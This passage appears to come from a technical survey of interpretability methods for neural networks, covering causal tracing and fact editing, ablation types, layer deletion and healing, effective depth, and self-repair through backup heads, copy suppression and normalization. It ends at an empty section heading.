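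Experimenters can also check whether a probe responds to changes in a state as the model does. Li and Janson tested this for lenses, which turn an intermediate state into a prediction of the model's final output. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly, which amounts to zero-ablating all later layers. The tuned lens first passes the state through a trained linear map, which may rely on correlations that the model does not use. To check for this, they altered the state and compared the change in the lens's prediction with the change in the model's output. They also built a lens that keeps the model's own later MLPs and replaces the later attention outputs with constants. Its predictions followed the model's output more closely than the tuned lens's did at every layer of GPT-2 XL.

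### Locating a fact and editing it

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, that should also be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues based their editing method, ROME, on this idea. ROME makes a small change to the output matrix W of one MLP so that Wk = v. Here k is the MLP's vector of neuron activations for a subject such as the Space Needle, and v is a vector optimized to produce a new answer, such as "Paris". Of the changes that satisfy this equation, ROME chooses the one that least affects W's outputs for other inputs.

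In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing results for individual facts predict how well those facts can be edited. They traced 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly, then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, stronger tracing effects were weakly correlated with less successful edits (−0.13).

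ROME's high success rate may explain part of this. Its average score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. It added the most when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer to a noised prompt, a task they had designed to resemble tracing.

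They suggest that information about a fact accumulates over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. This is possible because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and an edited MLP can add a vector large enough to outweigh the old signal. If edits work this way, a changed answer is weak evidence that the original fact is gone. The experiments used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the results could differ for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

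In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a similar problem with truthfulness. They trained a probe on each of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B to tell truthful answers from false ones, and picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Adding a "truthful" direction to these heads' outputs improved the model's answers far more than doing the same at 16 random heads, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special. They then used preference training to find the best possible edit for each set. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both sets did nearly as well as training all the heads.

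A stricter test optimized edits to 24 random heads, one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as the 16-head edits, though none of the five heads had an accurate probe, so the heads chosen using probes are not the only place from which to control what the model writes. The chosen heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, so the probes may have identified something real about how the model ranks given answers.

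Tracing results for a single fact also vary with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the phrasing, and the link between the Space Needle and Seattle to layer 14 or 18. These are only a few prompts, but they suggest one reason why tracing a fact might not predict the best layer for editing it.

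Causal tracing is more useful when averaged over many facts. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary language models with models that fill in masked words in any order. In both kinds, tracing and editing both pointed to the MLPs in the early to middle layers at the last subject token. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose their layers by testing edits directly. Hase and colleagues likewise credit tracing with finding the right token position. Causal tracing seems to show roughly where a model recalls facts in general, but not which layer holds a particular fact.

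| Method | What it can show | Common false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Later layers depend on receiving something like the component's usual output | The component supplied everything the model lost |
| Mean ablation | The answer depends on how the component's output varies across the chosen texts | A component with no measured effect does nothing |
| Resample ablation | The answer depends on the component responding to this text and not another | All the damage is lost information |
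| Optimal ablation | How much the model loses even with the best constant in the component's place | A small loss means that the component doesn't carry the feature |
| Corrupting a clean run | The original activation was necessary for the answer | No change means no role, although another component may be enough |
| Restoring a corrupted run | The restored activation is sufficient for the answer | No change means no role, although the answer may need a second component too |
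| Causal tracing | Which states carry enough about the subject to recover a fact | The traced layer stores the fact and is the best place to edit it |
| Path patching | How one component affects another directly | The direct effect equals what the model would lose without the component |
| Probing | A classifier can recover the property from the activations | The model computed the property and uses it |
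| Editing | A change at this place can control the answer | The original mechanism was at this place, and the edit removed it |

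## What happens when whole layers are removed

Deleting a whole transformer layer removes both its attention and MLP outputs, so x(l+1) = x(l). The next layer receives a vector without the deleted layer's additions, but the vector still has the right number of dimensions, and the earlier layers' contributions lie along the same directions as before.

Three layers without residual connections compute f3(f2(f1(x))). Deleting the second leaves f3(f1(x)), so the third layer receives the outputs of f1, though its weights were trained on the outputs of f2. The outputs of f1 may represent the same properties along unrelated directions, and the third layer has no other input.

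Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared image classifiers with and without residual connections, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer network without residual connections reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block from a 54-block residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where accuracy fell modestly. The residual network had no special training for missing blocks.

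### Paths through a residual network

Veit and colleagues explain this by writing out the network in full. With three blocks, the output is

y3 = y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0)) + f3(y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0)))

As with linear layers, n blocks give 2^n paths, so there are eight here. Deleting the second block leaves

y3 = y0 + f1(y0) + f3(y0 + f1(y0))

and four paths: around everything, through f1, through f3, and through f1 then f3. The plain chain has only one path, which every deletion breaks.

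Deleting any block halves the number of paths, but the damage differs greatly from block to block, so the fraction of paths lost doesn't measure how much computation is lost. The surviving paths also don't make separate, fixed contributions that can be added up, because the blocks are nonlinear.

When Veit and colleagues deleted ten of the 54 blocks, the error rate rose from about 6 per cent to around 20 per cent. About a thousandth of the paths remained (they give a millionth, but 2^44 divided by 2^54 is 1/1,024). Deletion mostly destroys long paths. Deleting d of n blocks leaves a fraction C(n − d, x)/C(n, x) of the paths that go through x blocks, where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. Deleting ten of 54 leaves 34 per cent of the paths through five blocks, but only 0.04 per cent of those through 27, the average length.

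Veit and colleagues also measured the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust weights, along paths of different lengths. Almost all of it came through short paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, and its error rate was 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent for ordinary training. These results support their description of a residual network as something like an ensemble of short networks. However, gradients show which paths shaped the weights, and are only indirect evidence of which paths a trained network needs for its answers.

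### Deleting layers from language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the single-deletion test in transformers in an appendix. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a larger test on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted each layer in turn, or swapped two neighbouring layers, without further training. The models generally kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy. Deleting the first layer was again catastrophic, and they suggest that this layer acts as an extension of the embedding. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Both layers still add to the residual stream after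 a swap, so their order seems to matter less than their presence.

To choose which layers to delete together, *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) ranks them by Block Influence, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after the layer. If the stream has norm 40, a layer that adds an orthogonal vector of norm 10 scores 0.03, and one that adds an orthogonal vector of norm 4 scores 0.005. A layer that writes one small but essential feature could therefore score low and be among the first removed.

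Men and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked layers, about a quarter of each model's parameters, and did not retrain. The table gives scores before and after the deletion on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage), and XSum (writing a summary).

| Model | Share removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 27.1% | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
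| Llama2-13B | 24.6% | 55.0 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 66.6 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 24.2% | 53.9 → 45.8 | 67.6 → 57.0 | 20.8 → 0.0 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 24.7% | 59.5 → 52.1 | 71.1 → 60.6 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

The two smaller models almost completely lost the ability to write a summary, though Llama2-7B kept nearly all of its exam score. (For Llama2-13B, the paper's introduction gives an MMLU score of 52.2 after deletion, not 54.7.) Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the four models kept 85 to 92 per cent of their scores. That average understates the damage, because the intact models scored at chance on some tests. Intact Llama2-7B, for example, scored 33 per cent on a three-way choice and 50 per cent on a two-way choice, so deletion could hardly lower either score.

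Late layers are generally easy to remove, but the last layer was an exception. Deleting it from Llama2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Most of the increase came from the MLP, since deleting only the attention block raised perplexity to just 7.65.

### Deletion followed by healing

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted consecutive layers and, in some runs, then briefly trained the shortened model on general web text, which they call healing. To choose which n layers to delete, they measured the angle between the residual stream entering and leaving each stretch of n layers, and picked the stretch with the smallest angle. If that angle is small, the layer after the gap receives nearly its usual input.

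The models tested ranged from 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. As more layers were removed, MMLU scores stayed roughly level and then dropped sharply to chance. The drop came when 45 to 55 per cent of layers had been removed in the Llama-2 family, 35 per cent in Mistral-7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the Qwen family. Healing, which means fine-tuning the model after removing layers, shifted these points only slightly, so MMLU scores depended mainly on what remained after the removal.

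Without healing, next-token prediction collapsed at about the same point as the exam scores. With healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily, even past the point where MMLU accuracy fell to chance. A healed model can therefore predict web text fairly well while scoring no better than chance on MMLU.

Healing mattered most when Gromov and colleagues used a cruder rule, deleting the deepest layers except the last. Without healing, exam scores soon fell to near chance, but healing brought them close to those from the angle-based method. It used at most 328 million tokens, less than 0.02 per cent of the 2 trillion used to pretrain Llama-2. Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing repairs the mismatch at the gap and adds no new knowledge.

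That conclusion is plausible, because so little general text is unlikely to have taught the model the material on an exam. If so, the score before healing can underestimate what the remaining weights hold. But healing trains adapters throughout the shortened model, which could compensate for some of the deleted layers. A healed score therefore shows what the model can quickly recover, and the score before healing is better evidence of what the original weights can do on their own.

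### How much of their depth models use

The deletion experiments from 2024 used models that are now several generations old, but newer models show a similar pattern. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models contribute far less to the residual stream than layers in the first half. To test whether computations at later token positions build on a layer's output, they also skipped the layer at early positions only and measured the change at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had little effect on later positions, which suggests that late layers mainly refine the current prediction.

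Sun and colleagues (2025) call this pattern the curse of depth and trace it to normalization before each block. As the stream's norm grows, dilution weakens a block's response to any given change in the stream, so the change passes through almost unaltered. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, found a similar pattern in seven families of protein models, usually stronger in the larger models. In one family, ESM3, the early layers had the weakest effects instead.

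In *CascadeFormer*, Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026) offer another explanation, based on training. An early layer receives gradients through every layer after it, whereas a late layer receives them through only a few. They count these sources by layer rather than by full path, so the number falls linearly with depth instead of exponentially. Repeating the last four layers of an eight-layer model several times, with shared weights, made late layers more important, but rescaling the gradients to equal size did not. However, a repeated layer also does more computation, which may explain part of the increase.

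Even when late layers contribute little, a shorter model may not do as well. In *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, Lawson and Aitchison (2025) trained 12-layer models that could skip middle layers for some tokens. Without a penalty for using those layers, the models skipped almost nothing. With the penalty, they did no better than ordinary models that had fewer layers and used similar amounts of compute.

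*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* calculates its count of distinguishable stream states, D, from the similarity between layers:

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), summed over k from 1 to L − 1

Here L is the number of layers and ρ(k) is the average similarity between stream states k layers apart. D equals L if the states have nothing in common (every ρ(k) is 0) and 1 if they are all the same (every ρ(k) is 1).

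Accumulating updates is enough to make D small, even when the updates are unrelated. If three layers make equally large, unrelated updates, the state after layer 2 contains the state after layer 1 plus one new update, and the similarity between the two states is 1/2. By the same rule, the similarity is 2/3 between the states after layers 2 and 3, and 1/3 between those after layers 1 and 3. So ρ(1) is 7/12, ρ(2) is 1/3, and D is 3/2. For L such layers, D is 2L/(L + 1), which stays below 2 however deep the model is.

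In models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, D ranged from 1.15 to 2.30. Fifteen of the 16 models fell below the reference value, mostly by 20 to 44 per cent. Models with random weights gave similar results. In the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, D was 2.1 per cent of the model's depth with trained weights and 2.2 per cent with random weights. This supports the paper's warning against reading a low D as a sign of idle layers. D was also worse than Block Influence at picking layers to delete.

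### Lost content or a disturbed stream

Part of the damage from ablating a block may come from spoofing rather than lost content, because some points in a network may be fragile to any disturbance of a given size. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in a vision network that combines attention with Mamba blocks, a recurrent alternative to attention. They ablated the output of one attention or Mamba block at a time and left the MLPs in place.

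Replacing a block's output x with its average x̄ changes the residual stream by x̄ − x. For comparison, Kousar and Zia added the same change with its entries shuffled, which they call a size-matched null. If the ablation changes three entries of the stream by (3, −1, 0), a shuffled version might change them by (0, 3, −1). The shuffled change has the same norm and is added at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

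In the smallest of three MambaVision models, ablating a block lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled changes lowered it by almost the same amount, with an average difference of 0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, an attention-only vision transformer, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the test can detect lost content. Shuffling can also lower accuracy in its own right by putting large values into entries that are normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, it lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation.

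The difference in MambaVision is small partly because removing its blocks did little damage. Kousar and Zia therefore also measured the differences as a share of the damage, where 0 means that the shuffled changes reproduce each block's damage and 1 means that the differences are as large as the damage. The smallest MambaVision model scored 0.20, close to the 0.24 of Swin-T, an attention-only network that also works in stages of falling resolution. DeiT-Small scored 0.91. Language models, like DeiT-Small, keep one format throughout, so the MambaVision result may not carry over to them. It does show that we can't use a drop in accuracy to measure a block's contribution without comparing it with the effect of shuffled changes.

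When Kousar and Zia ablated all six attention blocks of the smallest model together, it lost 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from ablating each block separately. It lost 7.8 points when they instead shuffled the changes to the same blocks, using the same shuffle within each stage so that changes that had reinforced one another still did. Most of the damage from the joint ablation therefore came from lost content that the single ablations had not revealed.

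### What a skippable layer may still hold

The MambaVision result shows why a layer can hold information even if the model works without it. Two layers can back each other up, like the components of an OR circuit, in which case deleting one at a time won't detect either. Deleting a long stretch of layers together is a stronger test. Llama-2-70B could lose up to roughly half its layers before its exam scores collapsed, so the remaining layers were enough to answer most of the same questions. The deleted layers may still have held copies of the knowledge needed for those questions, or knowledge that the exam didn't cover.

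Multiple-choice tests can also hide a gradual loss. Suppose the right answer's logit leads the next best by 3, and deleting layers cuts the lead to 0.5. The model is now much less certain, but it still picks the right answer, so its score doesn't change. As more layers are deleted, the score would stay flat and then drop suddenly, which is what Gromov and colleagues saw.

*Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites experiments on Llama and Qwen models in which the layers that looked redundant changed substantially with the objective used to rank them. This suggests that redundancy is not a fixed property of a layer.

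Tasks with many steps leave less room for error. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake 82 per cent of the time, but only 36 per cent of the time if its accuracy per step is 95 per cent. In Llama-2-70B, scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, began to fall as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers, while MMLU scores held steady.

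They doubt that answer length explains this, because MMLU scores also held when the model wrote out its reasoning first. They suggest that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. The comparison is imperfect, since the intact model scored about 69 per cent without written reasoning and about 43 per cent with it, so the reasoning may have contributed little to its answers. HellaSwag scores also fell immediately, although that test only requires choosing between short continuations.

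*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters underused their depth regardless of the task's demands, as did versions trained for reasoning. The losses on GSM8K don't necessarily contradict this, because the study measured depth use partly by how much each layer changes the direction of the residual stream, and a small change can still supply something that a calculation needs.

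## How other components make up for an ablated one

When researchers remove a component, the residual stream still carries content from earlier layers forward, but later layers receive a changed input. Some components in those layers then produce different outputs, which can partly make up for the missing one. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens within a single forward pass and doesn't change the weights, unlike recovery through further training.

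Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it for single attention heads with a subtraction:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Replacing its output with its output on unrelated text brings the direct effect to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If nothing later in the network changed in response, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has made up for three-fifths of the lost direct effect.

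Self-repair can also be negative. If the logit fell by 0.7, self-repair would be −0.2, because later components that relied on the head now do worse. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage. The formula gives only repair minus breakage, so the result can be zero even when both are large.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known case is in GPT-2 small, when it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out in 2022 which heads perform it. Three "name-mover" heads attend from the end of the sentence to the name that appears only once and raise its logit. When the researchers ablated these heads, eight other heads, called backup name-movers, raised the logit of the same name more than they had before.

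Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well backup heads compensate for ablated name-movers. Normally, the correct name's logit exceeds the other name's by 2.57. Ablating all three name-movers lowers this margin by only 0.28, to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name-movers and the backups together does 1.9 times the damage expected from their separate effects.

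McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour between whole layers. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. In their examples, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the model's original answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They note that this repair is usually incomplete.

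McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than losing the layer's direct effect alone would do, even though ablation can also harm later layers that use its output. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so trains it to work without them, can't explain this result because the model was trained without any form of it.

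It's also unclear how complete the replacement was. Layer 20 made up for some of layer 18's lost effect on the answer, but layer 18 may also have written features that other layers use. McGrath and colleagues note that only further experiments with several ablations at once could show whether layer 20 replaced those features too.

### Repair without a backup

Rushing and Nanda extended the search for self-repair to single heads and ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. They also found self-repair after ablating heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so no later head or MLP can compensate.

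The explanation is the final normalization. It divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's norm. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, which lowers the factor to S′ and enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 rather than 0.5. The difference of 0.19 is self-repair that occurs without a response from any other component.

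Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91 per cent of those tokens under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation, and all of them under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, normalization offset about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because self-repair as a share of direct effect can take extreme values, so they capped it between 0 and 100 per cent.

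Repair can also come from components that normally cancel part of what the ablated component writes, such as the erasing heads that Janiak and colleagues studied. After the ablation, these components subtract less, so the logit falls by less than the ablated component's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. McGrath and colleagues had already seen it in late MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the model's answer less after an ablation.

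Within those layers, a few neurons account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated one head and looked at the final MLP layer, which has 11,008 neurons. In more than 40 per cent of cases, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect. The neurons involved change with the text. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in opposite directions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

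In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described an erasing attention head, 10.7, in GPT-2 small. When the model is about to predict a token that appeared earlier in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit, which they called copy suppression. On the IOI task, ablating the name-movers weakens the prediction that the head responds to, so it lowers the logit less.

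### Looking for backups after the loss

Experimenters usually rank components by their effect on the intact model. A component that matters only when others are missing, as in an OR circuit, will rank low. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen set of primary heads already removed. Their method, conditional co-ablation, ranks a head u by how much its effect grows:

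score(u) = E(u, primary heads removed) − E(u, primary heads present)

E measures how much ablating u changes the logits. For each prompt, it is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If ablating u lowers one token's logit by 0.2 when the primary heads are present, E is 0.01. If it lowers that logit by 2 when they are removed, E is 1, and u scores 0.99. A head whose ablation lowers the logit by 2 in both cases scores zero, even if the head is important.

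Gong and colleagues tested the score on GPT-2 small, with the three name-movers as the primary set. The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, meaning a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1 per cent of the time. The best ranking based on the intact model alone scored 0.665. The best ranking based on heads' effects after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effects, scored 0.767.

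The improvement depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues tried 16 other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, and these gave an average AUC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Holding the normalization factors fixed raised the original AUC to 0.983, so rescaling of the residual stream alone doesn't explain the score.

To check that the top eight heads contribute to the repair, the researchers removed the name-movers and froze these eight at their outputs from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation between runs.

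The selected heads evidently matter, but they don't match the documented backups as closely as the AUC suggests. When Gong and colleagues removed the selected heads along with the name-movers, the margin differed by 0.99 from the one they got by removing the documented backups. Random heads came nearly as close, at 1.24. A simpler measure, the change in each head's direct effect on the two names, identified the documented backups slightly better, with an AUC of 0.971. But unlike conditional co-ablation, it requires knowing which two answers to compare.

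Results beyond this circuit are encouraging but weaker. In 11 of 12 tests on four mechanisms, the score agreed at least slightly with a separate measurement of how much each head contributed to repair, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that an ablation, as a single intervention, can't show whether a "backup" component switches on when another fails, as the name suggests, or always responds in proportion to its input. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to weaken the original signal in steps.

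Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had to judge whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single detail. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the judgment. They call these neurons the core.

Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m, and Δ is a(x′) − a(x). Setting the activation to a value v then amounts to a dose of

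λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal activation, 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither verdict, and −1 is the activation on the partner. Suppose the neuron's activation is 2 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. For the true statement, m is 1.5 and Δ is −1, so zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 1.5/(−1) = −3, which pushes the neuron well past its value for the false statement. For the false statement, Δ is +1 and the same ablation gives a dose of +3, so it strengthens the neuron's signal instead of removing it.

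With the formula, an experimenter can measure spoofing, the harm caused by the inserted value itself, for each pair of statements. Zero ablation is neutral only when the midpoint is zero. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the texts are balanced, but when a pair's two activations are close together, Δ is small and the dose can be extreme. In these experiments it reached a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from the same balanced set of statements gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on whether the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind.

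Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later components responded. They define a component's contribution E as the part of the verdict margin that disappears when they replace the component's activation with its activation on the partner statement. According to their account, it follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly the core's signal reaches the verdict through the component, and "own" is what the component contributes from other sources. A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight, because it offsets the core, and one with a positive slope is called a relay.

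One neuron in Llama, for example, has an output vector that points away from words such as "lie". On true statements, its fitted values are −0.011 for own and −0.032 for γ. In the intact model it contributes −0.011 − 0.032 = −0.043, which slightly opposes the right verdict. It contributes −0.011 at the neutral dose and +0.021 at a dose of −1. An experimenter who saw only the values for the intact model and the dose of −1 would report that the neuron had reversed its effect to compensate for the damage, although its slope, γ, stayed the same throughout.

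Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, mostly single neurons, and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They describe all 68 as following the law, but the test shows only that a component responds to the core, not that it responds linearly. They had also selected the 81 because their output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion is weak evidence about components in general.

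In a separate test of the line, the researchers fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at ½ and −½. The fitted lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model, but curves through the same three points predicted the responses considerably better. The response is therefore smooth and close to straight, but slightly curved. Beyond −1 it levels off, so the formula can't predict the effect of an ablation that amounts to a dose of −3.

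The weights partly indicate which components will respond. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction the core writes with the input weights of each later component, without running the model. Components with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The comparison doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it predicts a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope.

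### Backup or released opposition

Ahmad and colleagues compared their account with the original case of self-repair by applying doses to two of the name-movers in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that the reported backup happens when an opposition already present in the intact model is released.

However, the copy-suppression head's slope of −0.886 is much steeper than the next steepest, which is −0.127 for a backup name-mover. "Release" is a natural description of what the copy-suppression head does, since it lowers the correct name's logit, but by less after the ablation.

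It suits the backup name-movers less well. A negative slope shows that a head contributes more as the core's signal weakens, but the head may have supported the right answer all along. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.2, the head contributes 0.3 in the intact model and 0.5 at the neutral dose. The same numbers could describe a backup that increases its support or an opposition that weakens.

Gong and colleagues' measurements suggest that the backups are active even in the intact model and that their combined effect is positive, with a direct contribution of 0.57. The two studies measure contributions differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew as one, two and then three name-movers were removed, which fits a graded response better than a switch.

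Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that has no link to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after the ablation. Their experiment is also a weak test of repair through normalization. Normalization explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the components they checked, but they swapped activations instead of deleting them, and a swap doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector.

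Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, provide evidence that backup and copy-suppression heads respond to different things. In Pythia models on the IOI task, they removed the output of the heads that retrieve the right name, but only from the input of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads subtracted less, much as they do after a full ablation. The backup heads hardly changed or contributed slightly less, although they had responded to the full ablation. Copy suppression therefore depends on receiving the retrieved name directly, while the backup heads seem to respond to wider changes in the computation.

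### Three sources of repair

Gupta and colleagues also divide repair into parts that add up exactly:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose. R, or release, is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract. B is the change in what all other heads and MLPs contribute, and N is the effect of the final normalization. H is the remaining effect, the fall in the margin between the two names at the output.

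In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten most important retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Release supplied 0.32, backup 0.51, and normalization the remaining 0.14. Release can't get much larger, because the copy-suppression heads subtract only 0.41 in the intact model. With 20 or more heads ablated, backup was at least twice as large as release. Normalization never supplied more than 0.21, and beyond about 140 heads it made the loss slightly worse.

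In this model, then, most of the repair came from outside the identified copy-suppression heads. Some of that repair may still be release rather than backup in the ordinary sense, because B is a net figure for every other component, including any MLP neurons that normally erase the answer and now erase less of it.

The balance changes with model size. Gupta and colleagues ablated retrieval heads in six Pythia models so that each model lost a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. The table gives the results in logits, and the backup figure combines heads and MLPs. A negative loss means the margin ended up above its original value.

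| Parameters | Contribution lost | Release | Backup | Normalization | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

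The three smaller models more than made up for the loss. The 2.8-billion-parameter model made up for 46 per cent of it, and the two largest for about 32 per cent. The source of the repair didn't change steadily with model size, though. It was mostly release in the smallest model and entirely backup in the next smallest.

Backups in large models can have an effect even when the net response is small. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the net change across the remaining attention heads, excluding the copy-suppression heads, was 0.07. Freezing 34 backup heads at their normal outputs raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. Freezing the copy-suppression heads as well raised it to 1.02, more than the contribution originally lost. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in many heads may partly cancel in the total, but they haven't tested this.

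They found a similar pattern when they compressed the retrieval heads by quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. With 4-bit weights, 55 per cent of the loss in the heads' contribution reached the output in the smallest Pythia model and 91 per cent in the largest. In the OPT family, the share rose from 41 per cent at 125 million parameters to 98 per cent at 6.7 billion. When they pruned half of all heads, repair declined with model size if the pruning happened to remove many important retrieval heads, but random pruning showed no steady trend.

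If this holds more widely, a compression method that seems harmless in a small model could do real damage in a large one. But the evidence comes from a single task with template sentences, and the researchers left the copy-suppression heads out of both kinds of compression. Ordinary compression would affect those heads too, so the model might repair less of the damage.

### What a small loss means

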